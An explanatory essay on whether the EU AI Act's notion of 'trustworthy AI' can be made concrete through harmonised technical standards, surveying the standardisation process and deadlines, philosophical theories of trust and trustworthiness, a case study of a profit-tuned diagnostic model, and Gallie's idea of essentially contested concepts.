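# Whether trustworthy AI can be standardised when the concept is contested

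## Trustworthy AI in European law and the role of technical standards

"Trustworthy AI" is the European Union's term for the kind of artificial intelligence it wants companies to build and people to use. The term appears in Article 1 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the Union's general law on AI, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act does not define the term. For systems in sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or scoring credit, the Act sets broad requirements and leaves most of the detail to technical standards, in which committees of experts specify how to build, test or document a product.

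European product law has relied on technical standards for four decades, for toys and machines among other products. Trustworthiness is a less obvious subject for a standard than the strength of a toy's fastenings. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can deserve trust at all, and engineers, regulators and campaigners who accept the term use it to mean different things. If reasonable people can disagree about the word indefinitely, it is unclear what a committee achieves by writing tests for it, or what entitles the committee to choose one meaning over the others.

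### From the 2019 Guidelines to Article 1

The phrase "trustworthy AI" entered European policy through the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 experts from various sectors whom the European Commission asked to write ethics guidelines. The group's first draft called for AI systems to have an "ethical purpose" and to be technically robust. After public comment, the group published the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines say that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Lawful AI complies with all applicable law. The group spelled out the ethical component in seven key requirements. Robustness is both technical and social, so it covers accuracy and resistance to attack as well as the system's effect on society.

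The Guidelines were not binding. Most regulators at the time were responding to the risks of AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, but the Union then opted for binding rules. The Act kept the word "trustworthy" but not the Guidelines' definition of it. Article 1 says the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and promote the use of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, with strong safeguards for people's health, safety and fundamental rights. In the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, Article 3 defines dozens of terms, including "provider", "emotion recognition system" and "general-purpose AI model", but not "trustworthy". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 3 by rewriting the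 definition of "safety component" and adding definitions for two sizes of company, but did not add one for "trustworthy".

Recital 27 of the adopted Act (European Union, 2024) comes closest to defining trustworthy AI. It refers back to the 2019 Guidelines and summarises their seven requirements as non-binding principles. Recitals explain a law but impose no duties of their own, so the Act's only account of "trustworthy" is no more binding than the Guidelines it cites. Adopting the Guidelines' full definition would also have been awkward, because one of its three components is compliance with the law, which explains little about what the law itself aims to achieve.

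The AI Act's requirements can be read either as the definition of trustworthy AI or as means to achieving it. On the first reading, it makes no sense to ask whether a compliant system is trustworthy; on the second, it does, because the requirements might be insufficient. The second reading fits the text better. Article 1 refers to trustworthy AI in general, whereas the detailed requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems, the Act's category for uses that could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. If the requirements defined trustworthiness, the word would have no meaning for the large majority of AI systems, which fall outside that category. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also says the rules aim "to foster trustworthy AI", which presents them as means to an end.

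### How a legal requirement becomes a technical standard

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the AI Act borrows a model from product safety law. Under this model, which dates from 1985, legislation contains only "essential requirements", meaning the results a product must achieve, and standards supply the technical means. Most of the Union's other recent digital laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, do not work through product standards.

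Articles 9 to 15 set out the essential requirements for high-risk AI, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their wording is abstract, which *Making digital regulation work* (2025) describes as deliberate. Article 9, for example, requires the provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name) to reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. The Act gives no figure for "acceptable" and no procedure for measuring the remaining risk.

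To turn an article of law into a usable test, the Commission first sends a standardisation request to a standards body. The request identifies the legal provisions that need support and sets a deadline. For AI, the Commission sent the request to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies, and can decline a request.

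Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, then drafts the standards. Its experts come from companies, universities and civil society and join through their national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend as non-voting observers and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, take no part in the writing. The standards follow strict wording conventions. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility, so that a reader knows which sentences a product has to satisfy. Annex Z maps each standard's clauses to the articles of the law they support.

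When a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry, where any interested party may comment. The national standards bodies then vote on the final text. This takes time, and in October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to speed up the AI standards.

A published standard has no special legal effect on its own. The European Commission first assesses whether it delivers what the law requires. The Commission described how it plans to do this in a reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints against EU institutions. It will use its own staff, where in other fields it often relies on outside consultants, and will work from a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable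 way. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties rather than the competence or resources of the company behind it. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the European Union, which makes it a harmonised standard in the full legal sense. The Commission can withhold the reference if the standard fails.

Once a standard is cited in the Official Journal, a system that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. An authority can rebut the presumption, but it has to prove that the system breaks the law. Article 40, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, grants the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". A company that follows a cited standard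 on human oversight when it builds a recruitment tool gains a presumption about human oversight but none about the quality of its training data. It also gains no presumption that the tool is trustworthy, because the legal effect attaches to numbered articles, and applying them doesn't require a ruling on the word "trustworthy" in Article 1.

### Why firms follow a voluntary standard

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may meet Articles 9 to 15 by any method, provided that it can show the method is adequate, which is the part that takes the most work. Without a standard, as Bisconti and Galisai put it, every provider would have to invent its own proof, and every assessor would face evidence in different forms that are hard to compare. With a standard, the provider can point to a shared method that the Commission has already reviewed. The provider still has the same duty to comply,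 but anyone who disputes its compliance now has to make the case.

Certain European product laws let manufacturers assess their own products, without an outside body, if they have applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or "common specifications" covering all of the Act's requirements for such systems. Common specifications are technical rules that the European Commission may write if the standards bodies fail to deliver adequate standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans at that stage to use this power but would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient.

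Providers therefore have a strong incentive to follow the standards. A large company with a good legal department might defend its own method, but a small one will probably not try. This makes the drafting in JTC 21 more important than the word "voluntary" suggests. Most providers of high-risk systems are likely to treat the standards as what the law requires, and so, in practice, as what "trustworthy" means.

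### Two requests, two missed deadlines and the new dates

The Commission made its first request, C(2023)3215, in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The request covered the main technical areas of the proposed Act and set a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays.

A second request replaced the first in June 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), numbered C(2025)3871, brought the requirements into line with the final text of the Act and kept the list of deliverables as it was. It covers Articles 9 to 15, Article 17 on the provider's quality management system (its internal procedures for keeping products in line with the law) and Article 43 on conformity assessment, the check that a system must pass before it goes on the market. The work falls under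 ten headings:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after sale
- conformity assessment

The Commission ordered standards on ten subjects that are more tractable than trustworthiness, which is not among them. It wanted the standards to contain, where applicable, test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". This is a sensible way to commission engineering work, but it means that readers have to infer what the standards imply about trustworthiness from how they treat risk, data, oversight and the other subjects.

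The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision. CEN and CENELEC missed it, as they had missed the one before. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, shows that they published the first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, that month and were still developing the rest. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

The AI Act's high-risk rules were to start applying on 2 August 2026, with a further year for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover. The regulation of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates and came into force on 27 July. Its recitals list the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities among the reasons. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education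 and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of, or is itself, a product under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must make them comply by 2 August 2030.

The Commission said it set the second deadline because the subject is technically complex and new. Those difficulties would slow a committee down even if its members agreed on every word, so the delays do not prove that trustworthy AI cannot be standardised. The postponement does show how much the law depends on the standards, because legislators chose to delay the obligations rather than let them apply without standards to make them concrete.

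### Meaning, authority and testing

Arguments about standardising trustworthy AI tend to conflate the questions of what "trustworthy" means, who may decide, and what a test can check. The example of a recruitment tool that ranks job applicants makes these questions easier to separate.

People may disagree about whether a trustworthy hiring tool only has to reliably find the candidates an employer is looking for, or also has to treat the rejected candidates fairly. More data on the tool's performance would not settle this dispute about meaning, because the parties disagree about which data matter.

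Even if everyone agreed that trustworthiness includes fairness to applicants, someone would still have to decide how large a gap in success rates between men and women is tolerable. It matters whether a committee of experts, the European Commission, an elected parliament or a court makes that decision. The present division of labour only partly settles who does. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it checks whether a standard followed the proper procedure and matches the legal requirements, but that if both conditions hold, it has no power to interfere with the technical content. This leaves open whether the size of a tolerable gap between men and women counts as technical content.

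Finally, even if a body with undoubted authority sets the threshold, two laboratories may get different results from the same tool. Bisconti and Galisai point out that many AI models give different outputs on identical inputs, and that developers update them often, so a test at launch soon goes out of date. Properties such as bias depend on context, so a single score cannot replace trials in realistic scenarios. They propose requiring measured properties to stay stable within stated limits, instead of requiring identical outputs. They are less hopeful about general thresholds, because a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in software that moderates online posts would be unacceptable in a tool for medical diagnosis.

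Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A perfectly repeatable test can measure something that few people would call trustworthiness, and a committee can lack the authority to settle a matter that is easy to measure. The current lack of a good test for a property is also no evidence that the property is ill-defined.

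## What trustworthiness is and whether an AI system can have it

Most philosophers who write about trust agree that to be trustworthy is to deserve trust. They disagree about what trust is, and therefore about what someone must be like to deserve it. A machine could be trustworthy on some accounts of trust, but on others it makes no sense to call a machine either trustworthy or untrustworthy.

### Disappointment and betrayal

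Much of the modern debate goes back to Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*, in which she complained that the great moral philosophers had left only hints about trust. She gives the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, they might have been disappointed with him, but he would not have let them down, still less betrayed them. The neighbours relied on Kant, in that they acted on the expectation that he would keep to his timetable, but they did not trust him to keep to it.

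Baier explains trust as reliance on another person's good will. We can also rely on people's habits, their fear, or motives that have nothing to do with us, but that is not yet trust. She imagines a shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with no other shop still buy there, and they may count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, so they still rely on their fellow shoppers but no longer trust them. On this first definition, trusting someone means accepting that they could harm you while not expecting any ill will from them.

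Baier adds that we usually trust someone with something in particular, such as a child or a secret, and leave them some discretion over how to look after it. Good will is not enough, because a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way even if he meant it kindly.

Many philosophers now use the possibility of betrayal to distinguish trust from mere reliance. "Reliance without the possibility of betrayal is not trust," according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which also notes some resistance to the idea. A laptop battery that dies during a meeting is annoying, and its owner may have had excellent reasons to rely on it, but it has not betrayed anyone. Everyday speech is no guide to the distinction, since people say they trust their bathroom scales and rely on their cardiologist. The case for it rests on the difference between feeling annoyed and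 feeling betrayed.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as the probability that someone assigns, before being able to check, to another agent's doing a particular thing. By this definition, people are trustworthy when that probability is high enough to make cooperating with them worthwhile. A machine could meet this standard as easily as a person. Karen Jones, in *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, an undated draft, objects that such a category is useless because it lumps together people who act from fear, habit, vanity and virtue. It therefore explains nothing about them except that they are likely to do the thing in question, and offers no guidance on how to make anyone more trustworthy. This is a good objection to Gambetta's definition as an account of people, but it has less force for products, because buyers don't need to consider a product's motives. Someone who buys a smoke alarm,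 for example, wants it to go off in a fire.

### What makes a person trustworthy

Baier's essay defines trust, so readers have to infer her account of trustworthiness. On that account, trustworthy people bear good will towards those who depend on them and do not go beyond what others have entrusted to them. Onora O'Neill objected in 2002 that patients may trust a doctor simply for being professional, without expecting any good will. Jones, who had defended a version of Baier's view, came to think that "good will" was too vague. The term excludes too many trustworthy people if it means friendly feeling, but if it includes honesty, conscientiousness and integrity, it means only that the person has some decent motive.

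Under Jones's replacement definition, B is trustworthy with respect to A in a domain D if B is competent in D and would take the fact that A is counting on B there as a compelling reason to act. A compelling reason is one that other reasons do not easily outweigh, though an emergency might. A good friend meets this definition, and so does a conscientious doctor who doesn't much like the patient. An employee who meets every expectation only out of fear of punishment does not, because without that threat, the fact that someone is counting on the work would not move the employee to do it.

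Self-interest is a more plausible basis for trustworthiness on the account that Hardin (2004), in *Internet Capital*, calls "encapsulated interest". If you and I do things for each other over time and you want the relationship to continue, you have your own reason to look after my interests. That makes you trustworthy to me, whether or not you are fond of me. Nobody can have many relationships like this, and Hardin thinks most dealings with strangers online are too limited to support one.

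Jones replies with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* that Hardin himself uses. A merchant and an army officer profit together from army funds until the officer's posting ends, when the merchant keeps the money and denies that they ever had an arrangement. Jones concludes that the merchant was never trustworthy, because he had been following his own interest throughout. Hardin can answer that his account predicts the merchant's behaviour, since the relationship no longer had a future. They agree on why the merchant behaved as he did but disagree about whether to call his earlier conduct trustworthy.

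*Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) summarises two further accounts, by Nancy Potter and Katherine Hawley. For Potter (2002), trustworthiness is a virtue. Trustworthy people have a settled disposition, rooted in their character, to take care of what others entrust to them. Hawley (2019) requires no particular character or motive. On her account, being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, which takes caution in making them and diligence in keeping them. Her account still distinguishes trustworthiness from reliability. Someone who buys coffee at the same shop every morning is a reliable customer, but has never committed to coming back, so the owner has no grounds for complaint if they stop.

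O'Neill's account is the most practical. The British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency* reports that, for her, judging whether people are trustworthy means judging their honesty, competence and reliability. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her research on trust, quotes her as adding "in the relevant matters". She wants to know what evidence would let someone place trust intelligently, and she considers motives mainly as part of honesty.

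As O'Neill's added phrase suggests, the official use of "trustworthy AI" is incomplete. Under Jones's definition, someone is trustworthy to particular people in a particular domain, but Article 1 of the AI Act specifies neither the people nor the domain. A recruitment tool might be trustworthy to the employer and untrustworthy to the applicants. Specifying to whom and in what domain the tool is trustworthy removes some of the apparent disagreement about it, but not all, because an employer and an applicant may both have to rely on the same certificate.

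### The category-mistake argument

In 2019, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the Commission's expert group, called the group's central idea, trustworthy AI, "conceptual nonsense". *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) quotes him as writing, "Machines are not trustworthy; only humans can be trustworthy (or untrustworthy)." Metzinger also described the term as a marketing narrative that industry had invented. The two objections are independent, since whether a concept is coherent doesn't determine whether it is used for marketing.

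The conceptual complaint comes down to a short argument:

1. Something can be trustworthy or untrustworthy only if it has motives towards the people who trust it, or moral responsibility for what it does.
2. AI systems have neither motives nor moral responsibility.
3. Therefore no AI system is trustworthy or untrustworthy.

The conclusion follows from the premises. According to the argument, a spam filter is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, however badly it works, because the concept of trustworthiness doesn't apply to it as it does to a swindler, who can sensibly be called untrustworthy. The conclusion is therefore not a warning about AI.

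In 2020, Mark Ryan gave the fullest version of the argument that AI cannot be trusted. According to Freiman, Ryan sorts theories of trust into three families and concludes that none of them supports trust in AI. Affective theories require good will, which AI lacks. Normative theories require that the trusted party can be held morally responsible for its actions, which AI cannot be. Rational theories require only a prediction about performance. AI could meet that requirement, but Ryan considers such a prediction reliance, not trust. He recommends the term "reliable AI" instead.

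Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what trust is for. Al argues that trust and trustworthiness help people cope with being vulnerable, but only if the trusted party can respond to being trusted. Al answers the objection that people also trust animals and institutions by arguing that these could respond to trust, whereas "narrow AI systems" cannot. Al concludes that people should place their trust in those who can respond to it and whom they can hold responsible.

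Freiman fears that if people keep calling AI trustworthy, they will assign responsibility to things that cannot bear it, and so weaken accountability and liability. The AI Act gives some reason to doubt this prediction, at least in law. The Act places its duties on providers and other people and companies, and the word "trustworthy" in Article 1 does not let a provider pass those duties to its software. The word could affect ordinary users differently, since they do not read the Act.

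Freiman also traces the objection to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies the social side of knowledge, where the standard view is that trust depends on a human quality such as good will. Three ideas support this view: Baier's point about betrayal, Hardin's point that a trusted person may abuse their discretion, and Jones's 1996 remark that we cannot adopt an attitude of trust towards machinery. All three were writing about trust between people, an approach that Viehoff (2023) calls the "agent-centered" model, so it is unsurprising that machines fail the test. But the history of an assumption does not show that it is false, and Freiman doesn't suggest that it does. Freiman allows that a human-centred idea of trust may look outdated in an age of AI and may also be necessary for one, and predicts that the term "trustworthy AI" will remain in use despite the criticism.

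### Whether AI systems lack motives

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes more of the passage containing Jones's remark about machinery, and the longer quotation leaves more room for trust in AI than the remark alone suggests. Jones writes that we can trust only things that have wills, but she interprets "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies, and she concludes that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Al's conclusion is also limited, since it applies only to narrow systems.

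These qualifications weaken the charge that calling AI trustworthy is a category mistake, like calling a number coloured. No engineering could give a number a colour. But if an artificial agent could become trustworthy by acquiring a will, then AI is not the wrong kind of thing to be trustworthy, and the critics are claiming only that the systems of a given period lack something that trustworthiness requires. That claim needs evidence about those systems, and the evidence could change.

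The claim is easy to accept for much of what the AI Act regulates. A model that turns a loan application into a credit score, for example, has no attitude towards the applicant. Conversational systems that plan and act for a user are harder to classify, because they can change their behaviour when a user explains that something important depends on it. Jones's example of the frightened employee suggests testing whether the fact that someone is counting on the system still makes a difference once other explanations for its behaviour are removed. It is not obvious how to do this with a system that acquired all of its dispositions in training.

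An AI system might pursue goals, and even respond to a user's dependence on it, without being morally responsible in the sense that anyone could sensibly blame or punish it. A critic could therefore concede that AI systems can have motives and still argue that they can't be trustworthy. A credit-scoring model seems to have neither motives nor moral responsibility, so in that case the argument depends on whether trustworthiness requires either of them.

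### Whether trustworthiness requires motives

Simion and Kelp deny that trustworthiness requires good will or virtue. People ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer can be yes or no. Someone who answered yes would not change their mind on learning that the car has no character. Simion and Kelp conclude that accounts with this requirement are modelled too closely on human beings.

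They try Hawley's account first because it doesn't mention motives. A machine makes no promises, but one might treat its design as its set of commitments. The problem is that a badly designed system could then count as trustworthy. Suppose a developer builds a cancer-detection model that cannot recognise the simplest and most common tumours. It does everything it was designed to do, so it keeps all its "commitments" and counts as just as trustworthy as a model that finds those tumours. Hawley says that people take on further commitments when they enter a role, and one might reply that a diagnostic model does so by belonging to the class of diagnostic models. But the class as a whole has no design, unlike individual products, so it is unclear where these further commitments would come from. Hawley's account also allows someone to be trustworthy by committing to nothing, so a self-driving car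 that declined every journey would count as trustworthy.

Simion and Kelp propose that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its function. A system is maximally trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet the obligations its function creates for that task, and it is more trustworthy the closer it comes to this. Calling a system simply "trustworthy" means that it comes close enough for the purposes of the conversation.

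The account depends on distinguishing two sources of function. A design function comes from what the maker intended. An etiological function comes from a history of success. For example, hearts have the function of pumping blood because doing so benefited our ancestors, which helps explain why hearts still exist. Artefacts can have both kinds of function. A knife's maker meant it to cut, and knives still exist because they have cut well. When the two conflict, Simion and Kelp prioritise the etiological function. The model that misses simple tumours works as its developer intended, but diagnostic models exist because they find tumours, so it fails to meet its obligations and is less trustworthy than its rivals.

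Simion and Kelp also use their account to explain the lists of principles that policymakers publish. The *Ethics Guidelines* list seven requirements without explaining why those seven are the right ones. On their view, a property belongs on the list for a given system if the system needs it to fulfil its function. A credit-scoring model should be explainable, because people whom a lender turns down need to know why in order to improve their credit. A diagnostic model need not be particularly explainable to patients, who would often understand little of the explanation.

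Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that functions can create obligations for machines, in the way that a heart ought to pump blood, but he objects to the theory's account of which functions count. YouTube's recommendation system exists because it keeps people watching and so brings in advertising revenue, and it has promoted conspiracy theories. If every etiological function counts, the system is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, which Carter regards as absurd. Simion and Kelp could instead count only functions of representing the world accurately, such as identifying tumours or faces. YouTube's system would then rightly fail to count as trustworthy, but so would most other AI, including AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs. Carter sees no good reason to class AlphaCode, whose function is to produce working code, with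 YouTube's recommender. He offers this as a quibble with a promising theory.

Simion and Kelp say that AI should be safe and just insofar as this is part of the functioning that explains why the system continues to exist. Suppose employers keep buying a recruitment tool because it processes applications cheaply, and would buy it whether or not it was fair. On this account, the tool's history gives it no obligation to be fair to the people it rejects. The account can therefore do little to justify a law that requires fairness whether or not the market has rewarded it.

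Another defence of the term "trustworthy AI" rests on its usefulness rather than on a theory of trust. On this view, people want more than accuracy from AI systems, and "trustworthy AI" can cover concerns that "reliable AI" does not naturally cover. For example, some algorithms for detecting skin cancer perform well in testing but markedly worse on dark skin. Many are so opaque that nobody can reconstruct how they reached a diagnosis, and when a diagnosis is wrong, it may be unclear who should answer for it.

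This defence treats trust in people and trust in AI as two notions with a common core. Both require reliability, but also give a vulnerable person some further assurance in a risky situation. That assurance comes from good will or moral obligation in the case of people, and from features such as fairness, transparency and human oversight in the case of AI. On this view, trustworthiness requires motives in people but not in software. The defence excludes lifts and thermostats from the second notion on the grounds that AI systems act with more autonomy, are harder to understand and increasingly make decisions with serious consequences.

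Metzinger and Ryan could fairly reply that this defence changes the subject, since giving a word a second meaning doesn't show that the first one applied. Al would add that trust between people is the right standard because only a party that can respond to trust can serve the purpose of trust. The defence also takes its ethical features from the *Ethics Guidelines*, so it cannot show that those features are the right ones. But anyone who replaces "trustworthy" with "reliable" still needs a word for a system that is accurate on average and unfair to some of the people it assesses.

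### The people and institutions behind the system

Someone who trusts a bridge not to collapse can be said to trust the people who built and maintain it. Freiman finds the same idea in several writers on AI, who interpret trust in technology as trust in the people behind it. On this view, the machine itself is not what is trusted, so no one has to decide whether it has motives.

Joanna Bryson argued in 2018 that trust holds between peers, and that AI systems are not our peers. She also rejected the claim that machine learning is too complex for anyone to trace responsibility through it. Human institutions are also complex and autonomous, yet they remain accountable, in many cases because they keep records of who did what and why. When an autonomous car causes an accident, its manufacturer has to answer for it. Margit Sutrop (2019) likewise reserves "trust" for human-like AI and for the people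 and institutions behind AI systems, and uses "reliance" for systems that perform specific tasks.

The view fits the way European law assigns duties, but it does not fully avoid the philosophical difficulty, because the party behind an AI system is usually a company, and Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, concedes that Hawley's arguments put the burden of proof on those who believe in group trust, and tries to meet that burden with an account based on commitments. If Hawley was right, the idea of trusting a company faces much the same problem as the idea of trusting a model.

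The Commission wants harmonised standards to deal with the product rather than the company behind it, which is reasonable for product law. But if trustworthiness belongs to people and institutions, most of the standards will apply to something that cannot have it. The standard on quality management comes closest to the right object because it covers the provider.

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (January 2026), Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell take a more radical position, denying that complying with legal, ethical and technical standards can make a system trustworthy. They see trustworthiness as a relation that people take part in and experience, and that develops over time between a community and those who build and run a system. They draw on Ubuntu, a family of African philosophies in which people become persons through their relationships with others. They propose four principles for developers: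 communitarianism, respect for others, integrity and "design publicity", which means publicly justifying how a system works and why.

One of the two illustrations Amugongo and colleagues give is a system that helps doctors prescribe antibiotics. Patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers would agree on its goals, such as cutting inappropriate prescriptions without worsening outcomes. Patients could control later uses of their data without penalty. After launch, a committee representing all four groups would review the system's performance. Amugongo and colleagues describe how this could work but do not report a trial.

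Amugongo and colleagues recognise, as the other accounts tend not to, that people who have suffered surveillance or discrimination may be right to distrust a compliant system. But they don't distinguish being trusted from deserving trust. A community might trust developers after a long and warm relationship with them, even if their model makes bad predictions. Amugongo and colleagues also hold that standards and audits alone cannot produce trust, yet an auditor could check many of the steps they recommend, such as recording design decisions and setting up a review committee.

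### An accurate model tuned for profit

Suppose that a company sells a hospital a model that reads photographs of skin lesions. The model classifies 97% of lesions correctly, more than the hospital's own doctors do. It gives each lesion a score and recommends a biopsy if the score is above a threshold. The company also sells the laboratory analysis of biopsies, and it set the threshold low to earn as much money as possible. Nearly all of the model's mistakes are therefore false alarms, which lead to needless biopsies. The case is hard because the low threshold also catches a few cancers that a higher one would miss.

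| Account | Is the model trustworthy? | Is the company trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of performing (Gambetta) | Yes | Yes, as a supplier of accurate readings |
| Good will (Baier) | The question does not arise | Not about the threshold |
| Responding to dependence (Jones) | The question does not arise | Not about the threshold |
| Encapsulated interest (Hardin) | The question does not arise | To the hospital, perhaps; to the patient, no |
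| Virtue (Potter) | The question does not arise | No, if a company can have a character |
| Commitments (Hawley) | Yes, if its design counts as its commitments | Depends on what it undertook to do |
| Honesty, competence, reliability (O'Neill) | Competent and reliable, but it cannot be honest | Depends on what it disclosed |
| Function (Simion and Kelp) | Yes | Depends on its obligations to patients |
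| Reliability plus ethical features | Doubtful | Judged through the design of the model |
| Moral relationship (Amugongo and colleagues) | Not apart from its relationships | No, unless those affected had a say |

The model does well on Simion and Kelp's account whichever function it has. If diagnostic models exist because they find cancer, this one finds it very well, and the needless biopsies lower its score only slightly. If they exist because they make money, this one does that too. Carter's worry about YouTube therefore also applies to the diagnostic models that he thought the theory handled best.

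Baier discusses a shopkeeper in almost the same position as the company. Customers can rely on his concern for profit to make him guard against poisoners. They can also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't get in the way of his profits. The company's wish to sell a good product explains the 97 per cent and benefits both sides. But the company chose the threshold for revenue, and a patient who found out could reasonably feel betrayed. Jones would ask what the company would have done if a higher threshold had brought in more revenue. It would presumably have raised the threshold and missed more cancers, so the patients' dependence on the company was never its reason for acting.

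On Hardin's account, the hospital has grounds to trust the company that the patient lacks. The hospital can cancel the contract, so the company has an interest in keeping it satisfied, but a patient who comes in once has no such power. Hardin does not think this leaves the patient helpless, because third-party certification is one way people secure good behaviour from those they must rely on but have no grounds to trust. A certificate of the model's accuracy would give the patient a reason to rely on the model, but would leave open whether anyone deserved trust.

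For Hawley and O'Neill, much depends on what the company said. It broke a commitment if it promised clinically optimal advice, and it was dishonest if it hid how it had set the threshold. A company that promised only 97 per cent accuracy and published its reasons for the threshold would have a much better case on both accounts, even though the patient would have the same needless biopsy. Hawley could still argue that selling medical products brings commitments of its own.

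Amugongo and colleagues would look at how the company chose the threshold. If patients and doctors had met to weigh missed cancers against unnecessary surgery, they might have chosen the same one, and on the relational account their involvement could make the system acceptable. The two models would then be identical, so no test of the finished product could distinguish them.

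## Essentially contested concepts, and whether trustworthy AI is one

People who disagree about whether a medical model is trustworthy may agree on every fact about it. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued that some disputes of this kind never end, and that the people in them can still be arguing sensibly. He gave the concepts of art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life as examples. If trustworthy AI is another such concept, a committee can define it but cannot expect argument to persuade every informed person to accept its definition.

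### Gallie's rival teams

Gallie imagines a sport something like skittles. Every team bowls at targets, but each specialises in a different quality, such as speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. Every team needs a little of each quality, but the teams rank them differently. The sport has no points, season or referees, and Bowker and Atkinson (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, call it "a championship with no scoreboard". The champions are the team that plays best, and every team's supporters say that theirs does. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following. Rival supporters may admit that it is the "effective" champion, but they still insist that their own team plays better.

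A scoreboard would not help, because the supporters would disagree about what should earn points. Gallie defines essentially contested concepts as those whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". He sets seven conditions for them:

1. The concept is evaluative. To apply it is to credit someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is internally complex. It has several parts, but people value it as a whole.
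3. People can describe it in various ways, ranking its parts in different orders, without contradicting themselves.
4. It is open to change. New circumstances can alter what counts as the achievement, and nobody can say in advance how.
5. Each party knows that others use the concept differently, has some grasp of their criteria, and defends its own use against theirs.
6. All parties derive their use from an exemplar whose authority they accept.
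7. It is plausible that continued competition between the parties develops the exemplar's achievement as well as circumstances allow.

Gallie added the exemplar and the benefits of competition because the other five conditions would also fit a dispute between people who are merely confused. In the bowling example, the exemplar is an earlier team, or a line of teams, that everyone admires and tries to imitate. Some supporters were most impressed by its speed and others by its aim, so they came to hold different ideas of the same game.

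Gallie admits that none of his real examples fits his conditions perfectly. Democracy fits most of them well. Some people take it to mean mainly that a majority can remove the government, others that any citizen can reach high office, and others that citizens take a continuous part in politics. Its exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Gallie thinks the vagueness of this tradition does no harm, given how many movements claim inspiration from the French Revolution. But he is unsure whether competition over the word "democracy" makes anything more democratic, since it may only worsen conflicts between nations. Art has no single exemplar, because artistic traditions arose independently. Gallie says only that, in an intelligent discussion, it is fairly easy to see which tradition people have in mind.

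### Vagueness, ambiguity and missing evidence

Many long arguments about words have simpler causes than essential contestedness, such as vagueness. A vague word has clear cases and doubtful ones, as "blue" does for shades close to green. Waldron (2002), in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, explains that essential contestedness affects the core of a concept and not only its edges. Some people consider the United States a paradigm of democracy, while others, who want proportional representation or more power for the poorest, do not consider it even a good example. A dispute about how many errors a spam filter can make before it stops being reliable is about vagueness, whereas a dispute about whether an accurate but opaque system could be a model of trustworthiness is about the core of the concept.

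An ambiguous word stands for two or more concepts, and separating them ends arguments caused by the ambiguity. Some of the confusion about trustworthy AI comes from ambiguity, because some researchers use "trustworthy" for systems that people do trust and others use it for systems that deserve trust.

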